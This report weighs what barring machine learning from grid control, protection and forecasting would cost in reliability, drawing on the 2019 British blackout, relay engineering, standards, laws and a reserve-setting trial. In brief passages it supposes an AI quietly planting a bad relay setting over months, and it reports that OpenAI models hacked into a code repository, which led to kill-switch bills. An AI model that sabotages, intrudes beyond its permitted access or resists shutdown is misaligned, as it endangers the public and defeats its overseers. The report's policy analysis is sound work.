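# What keeping AI out of infrastructure control and protection costs in reliability

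## Control and protection functions, and where AI enters them

Power grids, water systems and industrial plants depend on automatic control and protection functions. A control function continuously adjusts a physical process, such as the output of a generator, the voltage on a line or the position of a valve. A protection function disconnects or shuts down part of the system when a dangerous condition appears. Engineers have traditionally built both from physical devices and written-out logic, together called conventional control. Over the past few years, they have begun to use machine learning (ML), which is software whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data. Some engineers, regulators and AI safety writers want ML kept out of these functions so that a society could switch off its AI systems and still have electricity and water. Others reply that keeping it out would make both supplies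 less reliable.

How much reliability a system loses without AI depends on the function. Control and protection functions differ greatly in speed and in what happens when they fail. These differences are clearest in electricity, because supply has to match demand at every moment.

### One disturbance, from milliseconds to hours

At 16:52 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a 400-kilovolt line north of London. Within 80 seconds, 1.1 million customers had lost power. The timeline below comes from the *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by ESO, the company that then balanced supply and demand on the British grid.

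The strike caused a short circuit, with about 21,000 amperes flowing into it from the nearer end of the line. Relays, the devices that monitor current and voltage and trigger a disconnection when something is wrong, tripped the circuit breakers, and both ends of the line were open 74 milliseconds after the fault began. Twenty seconds later, automatic equipment switched the line back on. The control path of this function runs from the sensor (the instruments measuring current) through the decision (the relay) to the actuator (the breaker). It is a closed loop, meaning that the decision takes effect without a person's approval, which no one could give within 74 milliseconds.

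The line protection worked as designed, but generators that should have ridden through the disturbance did not. The Hornsea offshore wind farm dropped from 799 to 62 megawatts (MW), a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant tripped, removing 244 MW, and roughly 500 MW of small generators on local networks disconnected automatically. In all, the grid lost 1,481 MW within about a second.

All the generators on a grid turn in step, and their common speed sets the frequency, which is 50 hertz (Hz) in Britain and 60 in North America. When generation falls short of demand, the machines slow down. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) describes what happens next in North America, where NERC sets the reliability standards. Inertia matters most for about the first 12 seconds, as the heavy rotating machines give up stored energy and slow the fall in frequency. Governors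 start to act within seconds and provide most of the response until about a minute has passed. A governor works like cruise control, raising a generator's output as its speed drops. At a typical setting, a 5 percent drop in frequency makes the governor raise output by the generator's full capacity, so a drop from 50 to 49.1 Hz (1.8 percent) makes it add 36 percent of capacity, provided the generator has that much to spare.

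In Britain, governors, batteries and other fast resources delivered at least 650 MW within eleven seconds and stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz. Then a gas turbine at Little Barford tripped, removing another 210 MW of generation when all the fast response was already in use. At 48.8 Hz, 76 seconds after the lightning strike, last-resort protection disconnected 931 MW of customer demand to save the rest of the system, the first such disconnection in eleven years (MacIver, *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system*, 2021).

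Control-room staff work on a scale of minutes. At 16:53, before the disconnection, they began calling up slower reserve units totalling 400 MW. Half a minute after the disconnection, they started instructing generators to restore the frequency. Control-room actions totalling 1,240 MW helped return it to 50 Hz less than five minutes after the lightning. The last customers had power again at 17:37.

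In North America a program called automatic generation control does much of the work at this stage, over a period of one to ten minutes. At least every six seconds it computes the area control error (ACE), the number of megawatts by which a region is out of balance. Leaving aside small corrections for metering and clock errors, the formula is

ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

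where B, a negative number in MW per 0.1 Hz, expresses how much help the region owes its neighbours when frequency strays. NERC gives the example of a region with B = −50 that has bought 300 MW but is drawing 310, while frequency stands at 60.01 Hz. The first term is −10, the second adds 5, and the region should generate 5 MW more. The program then signals generators to move. This is a closed loop with no learning in it at all, and anyone can check the arithmetic by hand. Automation and ML are separate matters, and a grid without ML would still be a highly automated one.

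The outcome in Britain also depended on choices made hours earlier. Operators keep a reserve of generating capacity or flexible demand to cover forecast errors and failures. ESO had arranged 1,022 MW of fast response for that afternoon, enough for the largest single loss it was obliged to cover (1,000 MW). The response needed for a given loss depends on the state of the system, which the planners estimated from forecasts of 29,000 MW of demand and up to 10,000 MW of wind. A forecasting model can therefore limit the response available to automatic equipment when lightning strikes, even if the model isn't connected to any breaker or generator.

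Ørsted, the owner of Hornsea, traced the wind farm's failure to turbine controllers that were running on the manufacturer's standard settings and reacted wrongly to a poorly damped electrical resonance. A software update fixed the problem. ML has to be judged against conventional control, including failures like this one.

### Dependability and security

A protection device can fail in two ways. It can stay still when it should act, or act when it should stay still. Engineers call the probability that it acts when it should its dependability, and the probability that it does not act when it should not its security. (Security here has nothing to do with hackers.)

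Take a relay that trips a line when the current exceeds a threshold. Suppose the line carries up to 1,000 amperes on its busiest evening. A direct short circuit draws 20,000 amperes, which no one could mistake for ordinary demand, but a fault through a tree or dry soil may leave the total at only 800. With the threshold at 1,200 the relay never trips on a busy evening and misses the weakest faults. With the threshold at 700 it catches every fault and blacks out the neighbourhood at dinner time. Writing I for the current and θ for the threshold:

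dependability = P(I > θ, given a fault)
security = P(I ≤ θ, given no fault)

Raising θ never raises dependability and never lowers security. A threshold can give perfect scores on both only if the two ranges of current do not overlap. If they do overlap, the engineer has to measure something else as well or wait longer before tripping, which gives the fault time to do more damage. PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report by relay specialists of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, discusses this trade-off between dependability, security and speed throughout. It notes that conventional protection works best when the conditions that call for action look very different from all others.

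The small generators that dropped out on 9 August had relays that were too sensitive. These relays disconnect a generator when a sudden shift in the voltage wave or a rapid change in frequency suggests that it has been cut off from the main grid. A frequency change of 0.125 Hz per second was enough to trip some of them. The main grid's own frequency changed that fast that afternoon, so the relays removed generation when the grid was already short of it. This was a known failure of security, and Britain already had a programme under way to change the settings. Less sensitive settings are more likely to miss a generator that really is cut off.

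### Three kinds of machine learning

The PSRC engineers point out that practically every relay is already a classifier. It computes a feature of the current or voltage and compares it with a boundary between "fault" and "no fault". Engineers set that boundary from physics and experience, whereas in a small trained classifier an algorithm sets it from labelled examples and can make it far more complicated. One such classifier is already in use. After a relay disconnects a single conductor of a three-conductor line, the other two can keep an arc burning at the fault, and reconnecting the conductor before the arc goes out fails. A neural network detects from the waveform when this has happened. It outputs one of a few labels, its parameters can stay frozen after training, and engineers can test it on as many recorded and simulated faults as they have.

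A reinforcement-learning controller learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, from a numerical reward for good results. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes the product of training as a control law, a mapping from the observed state of a system to the action to take. Testing it is harder than testing a classifier because each action changes the next state, so a small error can lead the controller into states that its training did not cover. PSRC lists control of a wide area containing a wind farm among the emerging uses.

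A large language model (LLM) is a much bigger network, trained mainly on text, that answers requests in ordinary language. An LLM agent is software that uses an LLM to choose and carry out a series of steps, such as searching a database, running a simulation and writing up the result. Developers usually build some randomness into LLMs, so the same question can produce different answers, and the models can produce plausible but false data. For these reasons, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the lead American and Australian agencies behind joint guidance from nine government bodies, write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings. This objection applies strongly to an agent that can control switching, but very little to a frozen arc detector, which gives the same output for the same waveform every time.

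All three share a weakness to distribution shift, in which new data differ from the data a model was trained on. Suppose a fault classifier is trained on records from a region of large rotating generators, which feed several times their normal current into a short circuit. The region then replaces them with solar farms and batteries, whose electronics hold the current close to normal. The same fault on the same line now produces readings much like those of heavy evening demand. A fixed threshold would also have difficulty with such faults, but an engineer can see from the threshold which ones it will miss. The National Academies committee found that existing ML methods, by contrast, have difficulty detecting whether a new input falls within the range of their training data. A model may therefore be wrong without any warning that the input is outside that range.

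### Where ML is in use now

Industrial engineers use the Purdue model to describe their systems in layers, with sensors and valves at the bottom and office computers at the top. CISA and ASD's ACSC give examples of AI at each layer, some established and some only potential.

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors, actuators | Source of data for training models |
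| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models in some modern controllers, for spotting anomalies, balancing load or keeping a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line, including operators' screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site, including stores of past data | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
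| 4–5 | Business networks | LLMs and agents for office workflow; analysis of exported plant data; detection of cyber threats |

Predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, and LLMs at levels 4 and 5. Errors at lower levels have faster and more physical consequences. Someone may have days to notice a wrong maintenance forecast at level 3, whereas a wrong trip at level 1 is over before anyone notices.

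Control rooms show much the same pattern. ERCOT, which manages about 90 percent of the electric load in Texas, describes its tools in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Ensembles of decision trees and other models forecast how much charge the state's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, from two hours to a week ahead. A tool for finding the errors behind odd market prices was still in development. The existing rule-based check is slow, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months.

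LLM agents are also in use, at a level above the equipment. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports that the California grid operator has a set of them in production. Each night they analyse more than 500 requests to take equipment out of service the next day, in under eight minutes, and human reviewers make the final decisions. Khuhro is an executive at the company that built the system, so the performance figures come from an interested party. In *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), the research institute EPRI showed an LLM assistant for control-room alarms, which recently began suggesting basic actions, and a second assistant, Raphson, for engineering studies. One planned role for Raphson is a protection agent that would run short-circuit simulations, check that relays work together and update their settings. An LLM might then have set the thresholds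 of a substation relay that contains no ML itself.

Wider surveys agree on the general picture, though they are either dated or thin on detail. CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries in late 2022 and early 2023, before most of today's language-model tools existed. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* picks out five uses for maturity and interest: renewable forecasting, assessment of grid stability, alarm management, visual inspection and the management of overloaded lines. These mostly support human decisions. *Market Insight*, from the analyst firm Verdantix, likewise finds that adoption is speeding up in forecasting and planning but is limited in real-time autonomous control. A ban on ML in closed loops would therefore remove rather little from today's control rooms. Most of the benefits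 lost would be from uses that utilities have yet to adopt.

### The dispute

Those who want ML kept out argue that people may one day need to shut AI systems down quickly because the systems are misbehaving or an attacker has taken them over. If the grid depends on those systems, shutting them down will cause a blackout, so officials will hesitate. Fixed logic can be read and tested line by line, and it keeps working when the AI is off. Operators who have stayed in practice can also keep working without AI, but CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on it may lose the manual skills they would need in a shutdown.

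Supporters of using ML in these functions argue that the grid is changing faster than conventional methods can handle. ERCOT says that traditional forecasting often falls short as wind and solar grow, and that AI-driven automation could make the system more reliable, reduce manual errors and improve real-time control. The PSRC engineers oppose replacing proven relays without clear justification, but they still judge classical algorithms inadequate or too complex to run in real time for some tasks, such as predicting instability or detecting arcs. On this view, a ban also causes blackouts, even in ordinary years when nobody needs to shut down any AI.

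## Deciding which functions and which kinds of AI a ban covers

People who argue about keeping AI out of the grid often have different bans in mind. One ban would remove almost nothing that utilities use today, while another would remove the forecasts used to set each day's generation schedule. Estimating how a ban would affect reliability requires specifying which functions it covers and which software counts as AI.

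### Four bans, from narrow to wide

Each ban in the table includes the ones above it.

| Ban | Functions that go | Functions that stay |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-decision ban: no generative AI making safety decisions | An LLM agent that could open a breaker, or declare a line safe to work on, by itself | LLM assistants that advise people; all other ML, including ML in relays |
| Protection ban: no ML in protection functions | The neural network that detects arcs; trained fault classifiers; learned logic in a plant's emergency shutdown system | Learned controllers; forecasts; advice to operators |
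| Closed-loop ban: no ML in any loop that acts without a person's approval | Reinforcement-learning control of a wind farm or its surroundings; trained models that balance load in local controllers | Forecasts and recommendations that a person acts on |
| Full ban: no ML in anything control relies on | Forecasts of demand, wind, solar and battery charge; ML assessments of grid stability; alarm assistants | Inspection of photographs of power lines; customer service and office work |

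Automatic generation control and ordinary relays stay under all four.

The safety-decision ban would take away almost no reliability today, because the Californian grid operator's outage agents and EPRI's alarm assistant both leave the decision to a person and would still be allowed. But it can be hard to tell who is making the decision. An operator who has followed an assistant's advice on a thousand alarms, and found it right each time, will probably follow it on the next one without checking, and then the LLM is effectively deciding.

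A ban on AI in protection removes a few working devices, such as the arc detector, and others that are still in research. It is less clear whether the ban should cover a relay whose settings come from an LLM, as they would with EPRI's planned protection agent. The standards bodies ISO and IEC treat using AI to design a safety function separately from using it inside one, in *Artificial intelligence* (2024). Whether a ban should cover design work depends on its purpose. If the aim is to keep the power on after an AI shutdown, the relay is acceptable, because its thresholds stay the same when the AI is turned off. If the aim is to guard against an AI system that has been misbehaving for months, the system could have left a bad threshold in the relay, so an engineer has to check the settings independently.

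A closed-loop ban covers AI that acts without a person's approval, and the benefits it gives up lie mostly in the future. That approval can be a strong safeguard or none at all. A reviewer with an evening to study a proposed outage may catch a mistake, but someone with two seconds to approve a voltage change can't evaluate it. The approval rule also treats similar uses of AI differently. Suppose software converts a wind forecast straight into a reserve requirement and buys the reserve. The ban covers the forecast because nobody approves the step. If a planner signs off on the figure each morning, the ban no longer covers the forecast, although the grid depends on it just as much.

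A full ban has a much larger effect than a narrower one because operators set their reserves from forecasts, and with worse forecasts they have to buy more reserve or run more risk. A full ban also has to specify how much indirect reliance on AI it covers. Weather services now run ML models alongside physical ones, so a utility with no ML of its own may still plan its day using a forecast from an ML model.

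### Which software counts as AI

A loose definition of AI can make a ban cover more than intended. CISA and ASD's ACSC define AI so broadly that it includes ladder logic (the written-out rules that run many industrial controllers) and some of the safety systems that shut plants down, though their advice is mainly about machine learning, LLMs and agents. A legislature that copied the definition without limiting it in the same way would ban conventional control.

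Limiting the ban to ML leaves another borderline case. A utility could forecast demand on summer afternoons with a formula as plain as

demand = a + b × temperature

where a computer fits a and b to past records. The formula's behaviour comes from data, so on a literal reading it is ML. The agencies would class it as traditional statistical modelling, which assumes that relationships are linear or nearly so. An engineer can read both numbers, work out what the formula will predict on a record-breaking day, and judge whether that is sensible. If a full ban permits such models, the utility falls back on an older way of forecasting. If it forbids them as well, the utility loses simple methods along with the modern ones, and the ban costs considerably more.

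A shutdown would also affect some kinds of AI more than others. An arc detector with frozen parameters can run on the relay's own processor, with no outside connection. An LLM agent usually depends on a large model in a data centre, shared with many other customers. If officials had to switch that model off, the agent would stop working but the arc detector would not. A ban meant only to preserve the option of a shutdown could therefore exempt small local models, provided nobody can alter them remotely.

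### What the agencies and the suppliers recommend

The agencies' joint guidance of December 2025 amounts to a safety-decision ban, with advice that leans towards a closed-loop ban. They warn that LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, but their wording is "AI such as LLMs", so it is unclear how much other AI they mean to include. They also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, though they do not forbid it. They cite safety and delays, and caution that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI does act, CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to set performance and safety thresholds below which a function returns to ordinary automation or manual operation.

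Forecasts and maintenance predictions remain acceptable under this guidance. In one of the agencies' examples, an ML system recommends when to take equipment out for maintenance. It can read plant data but not change anything, and staff log its outputs and watch for outliers.

An operator may not even know which of its equipment contains AI. Some control equipment now comes with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. The agencies therefore advise operators to keep an inventory of AI components, require suppliers to disclose them, and negotiate for the ability to turn AI features on and off. A utility could not comply with any of the four bans without such an inventory.

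Equipment suppliers had drawn a different line eight months earlier. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) is a briefing from a working group hosted by the cybersecurity alliance of the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body. Participants came from ABB, Honeywell, Schneider Electric and other makers of control systems, as well as NERC and Idaho National Laboratory. The briefing carries a notice that it does not reflect an official ISA position. The group sorts systems into three levels of criticality and treats generative AI separately from other ML at each level.

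The highest level consists of systems whose failure could have extreme consequences, such as safety-related systems in nuclear plants and grid control systems whose misuse could set off a cascading blackout. At this level, generative AI may guide an operator but may not take any action itself. Other ML may run in a closed loop and act in place of the operator, and the group notes its use in advanced safety systems. At the middle level, where consequences are moderate, generative AI may inform an operator who decides, while other ML may act by itself. At the lowest level, generative AI may take limited actions as a virtual assistant, and other ML may be fully autonomous. The group recommends red-teaming, in which testers imitate an attacker, for both kinds of AI at the upper two levels.

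The group calls the boundary between the highest and middle levels its "bright line", beyond which no fully autonomous generative AI is acceptable. This is a safety-decision ban, and it allows ML in the functions from which a protection ban would exclude it. The group is not entirely consistent, since it also writes that AI affecting the balancing of the grid "should be restricted", without distinguishing between kinds of AI. Its members also have a commercial interest. The group says that most suppliers of control systems already offer AI products.

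One of the group's fictional examples shows how much the narrower bans would still allow. A day-ahead forecast from a support vector machine, a standard ML method, is wrong. An AI assistant gives advice based on it, and an operator raises the limit on an electric-vehicle charging station. The chargers overload the local line, which disconnects and cuts power to the area. Because the operator made the decision, even a closed-loop ban would have permitted everything that happened. Only a full ban would have removed the forecast, and a conventional forecast might have been wrong too. The investigators in the story conclude that software checks against live grid measurements could have prevented the failure. Adding those checks would be a much smaller sacrifice than giving up ML forecasts.

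### Determinism and verifiability

The suppliers' group accepts ML in the most critical systems because it regards ML as deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. The group considers the randomness of generative AI unacceptable in a system that acts on its own.

The distinction is weaker than it looks. The randomness in an LLM is mostly a setting. If a developer makes the model always choose its most probable next word, it will give the same answer to the same question, apart from small numerical effects of the hardware, but that would not make it fit to control a breaker. ML also has the consistency that the argument depends on only if the model is frozen. The group itself notes that an ML algorithm can keep learning in use, in which case the same input may produce a different output a week later.

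Even then, it is the wrong property. Writing f(x) for the action a device takes on input x:

determinism: if x = y, then f(x) = f(y)
safety: for every x that can occur, f(x) is an acceptable action

A system can be deterministic without behaving correctly. For example, a relay that never trips is deterministic, but it provides no protection. Engineers need a way to establish that a system will behave correctly, and a system is verifiable to the extent that such a way exists.

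Testing alone cannot establish how a relay will respond to every possible input. Suppose a relay examines 32 successive samples of each of three currents and stores every sample as a 16-bit number. It has 2^1536 possible inputs, or about 10^462, of which a million test faults cover practically none. This hardly matters if the relay uses a fixed threshold, because an engineer can predict from the rule what the relay will do at any current, and a modest number of tests can confirm that the device follows the rule. If the relay uses a trained network, correct answers on a million inputs do not show that it will respond correctly to an input unlike all of them. The network will always give the same answer to that input, but the answer may be wrong.

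A device can also behave randomly and still be verifiable. For example, a car charger might wait for a random time of up to ten minutes after a power cut, so that the chargers on a street do not all switch on at once. The exact delay is unpredictable, but an engineer can show from a few lines of code that it never exceeds ten minutes.

Defenders of ML can reply that conventional software is not fully verifiable either. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* supports them with an example from nuclear plants. In the 1990s, printed circuit boards ran some safety functions, and engineers could test the boards' logic rigorously. By the early 2010s, small computers running well over 20,000 lines of code had replaced them. Some engineers considered 20,000 lines the upper limit for formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets its specification. In many of their licence applications,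 plant owners discussed performance testing as a substitute for formal methods, and the US nuclear regulator approved the upgrades.

Proof tools have improved since then, so 20,000 lines is no longer a firm ceiling. But a proof needs a specification, which is harder to provide for ML. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) lists as a typical challenge that a trained model implements its specification only indirectly. The model learns the requirement from examples. Nobody has written down exactly which waveforms count as an arc, and an engineer who could would have little need for the network. Mathematicians can still prove narrower statements about small networks, such as that no slight change to a particular input will change the answer. A small network with few inputs may even be easier to check than a large conventional program.

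Verifiability is the better criterion because it concerns what the device will do in untested conditions. Applied strictly, however, it would allow some small frozen models and exclude some large, complex conventional software. A ban on all ML in protection is cruder, but an inspector can enforce it without assessing every model.

### How the safety standards treat AI

The engineers who write safety standards have been moving towards a criterion like this. The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508 is the basic standard for electronic safety systems, and industries derive their own standards from it. It grades safety functions by integrity level, from 1 to 4. At level 4, a rarely needed function is allowed to fail less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

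The second edition dates from 2010, and Myklebust and colleagues called it somewhat outdated. They pointed out that existing safety standards did not cover the stages that ML adds, such as preparing data, training the model and monitoring its inputs for changes after installation. They expected safety functions themselves to use ML only in rare cases.

The third edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2026), uses software technology classes to clarify how the standard applies to AI. Roughly, engineers can develop and check class I software under existing safety standards, class II needs additional methods that are already available, and nobody has yet identified adequate methods for class III. In the draft of Part 1 that the British standards body BSI released for comment, the standard applies to class I, and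 to class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. That draft does not list class III as covered, but BSI's draft of Part 3, which deals with software, names all three classes, so the treatment of class III was unsettled at that stage. Under either wording, IEC 61508 does not prohibit ML as such, and the class depends on whether engineers have methods for checking the software.

None of this is in force yet. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC still listed the project as in development and showed no result. ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is further behind. ISO/IEC registered the project for Part 1, the requirements, in May 2024. Part 3, the worked examples, was only a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period in April 2026. According to an abstract for a talk hosted by exida, a functional safety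 consultancy, the path has been longer than expected and crucial methods may still have to be discovered. Until the specification is finished, a manufacturer that wants to use class II software in a safety function has no settled requirements to meet.

Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote in a mailing-list post that he expected people to ask after an accident today why he had taken the risk of using AI (Kindermann, 2025, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*). He added that at some point in the future he might have to explain why he had not used it.

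### Laws and bills

None of the texts discussed here is a full ban, few are binding, and none requires an operator to practise running with its AI switched off. CISA and ASD's ACSC state that following their guidance is voluntary. The suppliers' briefing has no legal force. IEC describes its publications as recommendations for international use, although a law, a regulator or a contract can make a standard compulsory. Binding rules on grid reliability and nuclear safety apply to American operators whatever software they use, but the suppliers' group complained in 2025 of a lack of regulatory guidance on AI.

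The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems used as safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk, as Myklebust and colleagues note. Operators may use high-risk systems but must meet duties that include monitoring after deployment. The Act takes effect in stages, so operators have to check which duties already apply.

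Montana has a law on the subject, but it requires little. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), anyone who uses a critical AI system to control critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk management policy, but may do so after putting the system into service. According to Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025), the law covers only ML-based systems that are a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", a term the definitions do not explain. Systems for narrow procedural tasks or preparatory work are exempt, which might include an arc detector or a forecast. Systems that give recommendations in natural language are also exempt, as long as a usage policy prohibits unlawful content. An LLM assistant in a control room could therefore fall outside the law, although LLMs are the kind of AI the nine agencies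 are most wary of.

The original bill would have gone further by requiring operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Legislators removed that duty, and the title of the amended Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) replaces "shutdown capabilities" with "a risk management policy". Two other states have considered bills that also rely on such policies. Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1521* (2026) concerns AI that controls a facility while no human is overseeing it, and would protect operators who follow their policy from some damages claims. A committee of the Ohio House reported a similar bill, Ohio General Assembly's *Am. H. B. No. 392*.

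California came closest to considering a full ban. The first version of Senate Bill 833 declared an intention to prohibit AI from making or executing a plan on critical infrastructure, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025). Because "making a plan" covers more than closed-loop action, such a law might have reached some forecasting and scheduling. Legislators had narrowed the bill by July 2025, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) recorded a 37–0 vote in the Senate. The narrower bill required state agencies to have a person monitor the AI and approve its actions in advance, but it did not cover private utilities. Agencies could substitute periodic reviews wherever advance approval would substantially disrupt the system. That exception would probably cover any function too fast for a person, and those are the functions that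 a closed-loop ban affects most. The bill stalled in committee on 13 August 2026.

Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed one enacted federal AI law at the start of August, which concerns sexual images published without consent. Two of the pending bills deal with shutting AI down. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the companies it covers to be able to shut down their AI. Its sponsors introduced it in July after OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked into a major repository of computer code (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Both bills are directed at the AI itself and the companies behind it. The government could order the shutdown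 of a model that a utility had come to depend on, and nothing in Steptoe's summaries of the two bills would require the utility to be ready for that.

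## Estimating what is lost in forecasting and reserve setting

Of the four bans, only the full ban would remove ML from forecasting. The loss is easier to measure in forecasting than in other functions because an operator can make up for a worse forecast by holding more reserve. Britain's grid operator has published results from a trial comparing its fixed reserve rule with ML models, and they show roughly how much more reserve it would need without ML.

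### From a forecast error to a reserve requirement

Suppose an operator has scheduled generation for six o'clock tomorrow evening. At six, demand is 600 MW above the forecast, wind farms produce 900 MW less than expected, and a gas plant delivers 200 MW less than scheduled. The operator has to draw 1,700 MW from reserve. On another evening, demand might be 600 MW below the forecast and offset most of the missing wind, so the reserve requirement depends on the total error.

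Covering the largest imaginable error would be too expensive. An operator instead chooses a risk α that it will accept and holds an amount R of reserve such that

P(total error > R) = α

R is then the (1 − α) quantile of the errors. Given a long record, an engineer could find R by sorting the past errors and picking the value that only a fraction α of them exceed. The British trial used α = 0.003. The British market works in half-hours, and a year has 17,520 of them, so reserve should fall short in about 53 half-hours a year.

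ESO (now NESO) traditionally set reserve requirements with lookup tables. Its staff drew up the tables twice a year, when the clocks change, from three years of records (ESO, 2024). The main upward requirement varied only by time of day and between weekdays and weekends, with a separate allowance for wind.

Adding more weather variables to such a table soon leaves too few records in each cell. Three years contain 52,560 half-hours. A table with a cell for every half-hour of the day, every month, weekdays and weekends, and five bands of wind speed has 5,760 cells, so each cell has about nine records. An error with a probability of 0.003 occurs about once in 333 records, so nine are too few to estimate its size. The engineer has to merge cells until each has enough data, or use a model that pools information from similar conditions.

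The Smith Institute, a mathematics consultancy, built ESO a set of models that pool information in this way. They are gradient-boosted trees, which are ensembles of small decision trees that each correct the errors left by the ones before. Evans, Kalair and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Reserve Setting*, fitted them with a quantile loss, a penalty that depends on the recommended reserve r and the actual error e:

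loss = 0.997 × (e − r) if e > r
loss = 0.003 × (r − e) if e ≤ r

A missing megawatt therefore counts 332 times as much as a surplus one. Adding a megawatt to r raises the loss by 0.003 in every half-hour that already had enough reserve and lowers it by 0.997 in every half-hour that was short. The two effects balance when 0.3 percent of half-hours are short, which is the target.

The resulting requirement changes with the weather. For 18:30 on 2 June 2021, the model started from a typical value of 3,553 MW. It added 473 MW because small wind farms on local networks were due to run at 30 percent of capacity, and subtracted 114 MW for the time of day. Several smaller adjustments brought the recommendation to 3,995 MW. Control-room engineers can see this breakdown for every recommendation. In an example from ESO, the model recommended about 700 MW above its baseline around noon on a stormy day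 and 50 MW below it that evening, when the wind dropped.

### What the British trial saved

The first results strongly favoured ML. Evans and colleagues reported that ESO's tables set too little reserve in 2.66 percent of half-hours between 2018 and 2021 (466 a year), compared with 0.43 percent (75 a year) for the model. The average reserve was almost the same (3,536 and 3,546 MW). The model's average shortfall was also smaller, at 397 MW instead of 744 MW.

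This comparison makes the model look better than it should, for two reasons. The tables' and the model's figures use different definitions of error, so the "actual" requirement for the same half-hour could differ greatly between them. The Smith Institute also picked its test days at random from the whole period, so the model had usually trained on days just before and just after each test day, whereas a control room has only the days before.

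Kalair (2024), in *Dynamic Reserve Setting*, tested later versions more strictly, training them only on data from before each test period. By then the operator was quoting a saving of about 300 MW per half-hour, which NESO's *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs* called an initial result. The table shows Kalair's results for upward reserve, which covers shortages. The yearly counts are the risk multiplied by 17,520, the number of half-hours in a year.

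| Method | Risk of falling short | Short half-hours a year | Average reserve saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.003 | 53 | – |
| ESO's existing method | about 0.006 to 0.007 | 105 to 123 | – |
| ML, six hours ahead | 0.006 | 105 | 266 MW |
| ML, at 8 a.m. the day before | 0.008 | 140 | 355 MW |
| ML, at 11 a.m. the day before | 0.011 | 193 | 541 MW |

All three models missed the target, and the one with the largest saving missed it by the most. ESO's existing method missed it too, with a risk that Kalair puts at about 0.006 for the six-hour comparison and 0.007 for the other two. Had the existing method met the target, the ML savings would simply have come from buying less reserve and running more risk. Kalair does not define "existing ESO model", but the term most likely refers to the seasonal tables, since the figures do not match those of the ML models.

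The six-hour model therefore saved 266 MW at about the same risk as before. The 11 a.m. model fell short in about 70 more half-hours a year than the existing method, so part of its 541 MW saving came from accepting more risk. Lowering the risk takes much more reserve. When Evans and colleagues raised the target of a four-hour model from 99 to 99.7 percent, the share of half-hours with a shortfall fell from 1.30 to 0.41 percent, but average reserve rose from 2,929 to 3,958 MW.

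One of Kalair's experiments indicates how much of the 541 MW was a real gain. Kalair gave the 11 a.m. model the actual mix of generation for each half-hour, which no operator knows in advance. The model's risk fell to 0.006 and its saving to 273 MW. Most of the other versions with a risk of 0.006 also saved between 264 and 308 MW, though some of them used similar information that would not be available in advance. A fair estimate is therefore that Britain would lose a saving of about 270 MW in upward reserve by going back to the tables, or about 8 percent of the average requirement in the 2022 report.

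The saving on downward reserve, which covers a surplus of generation, was smaller. The two day-ahead models saved 150 and 209 MW at the same risk as the existing method. Losing this saving would raise costs but hardly threaten supply.

Even 270 MW may be an overestimate of the loss from a ban, because the trial both replaced a table with ML and replaced a requirement set twice a year with one that followed the weather from day to day. A ban would forbid only the ML. Engineers could still update their tables every week, or use three bands of wind speed and a few seasons instead of the 5,760 cells above. Evans and colleagues tried linear regression early on but dropped it because matching the trees would have taken a lot of manual work. They give no figures for its performance.

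In *End-to-End Learning of Correlated Operating Reserve Requirements in Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch*, Shen, Chao and colleagues (2026) simulated a 118-node test network and had an algorithm learn how forecast errors in different zones should shape the reserve requirement. Running the network cost 4.8 percent less than with an ordinary covariance estimate, which is a competent statistical method, and coverage stayed above the target. A test network has none of the bad data and odd market behaviour of a real one, so the figure is only a rough indication of the gain.

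### Why a better solar forecast saved little reserve

The largest gain in accuracy was in solar power forecasting. Open Climate Fix, a non-profit company, built NESO a neural network that forecasts solar output from satellite images and weather predictions. According to NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026), it cut the mean absolute error (the average size of the errors, ignoring direction) from 650 to 233 MW for forecasts up to two hours ahead. A later version reduced the error to 190 MW.

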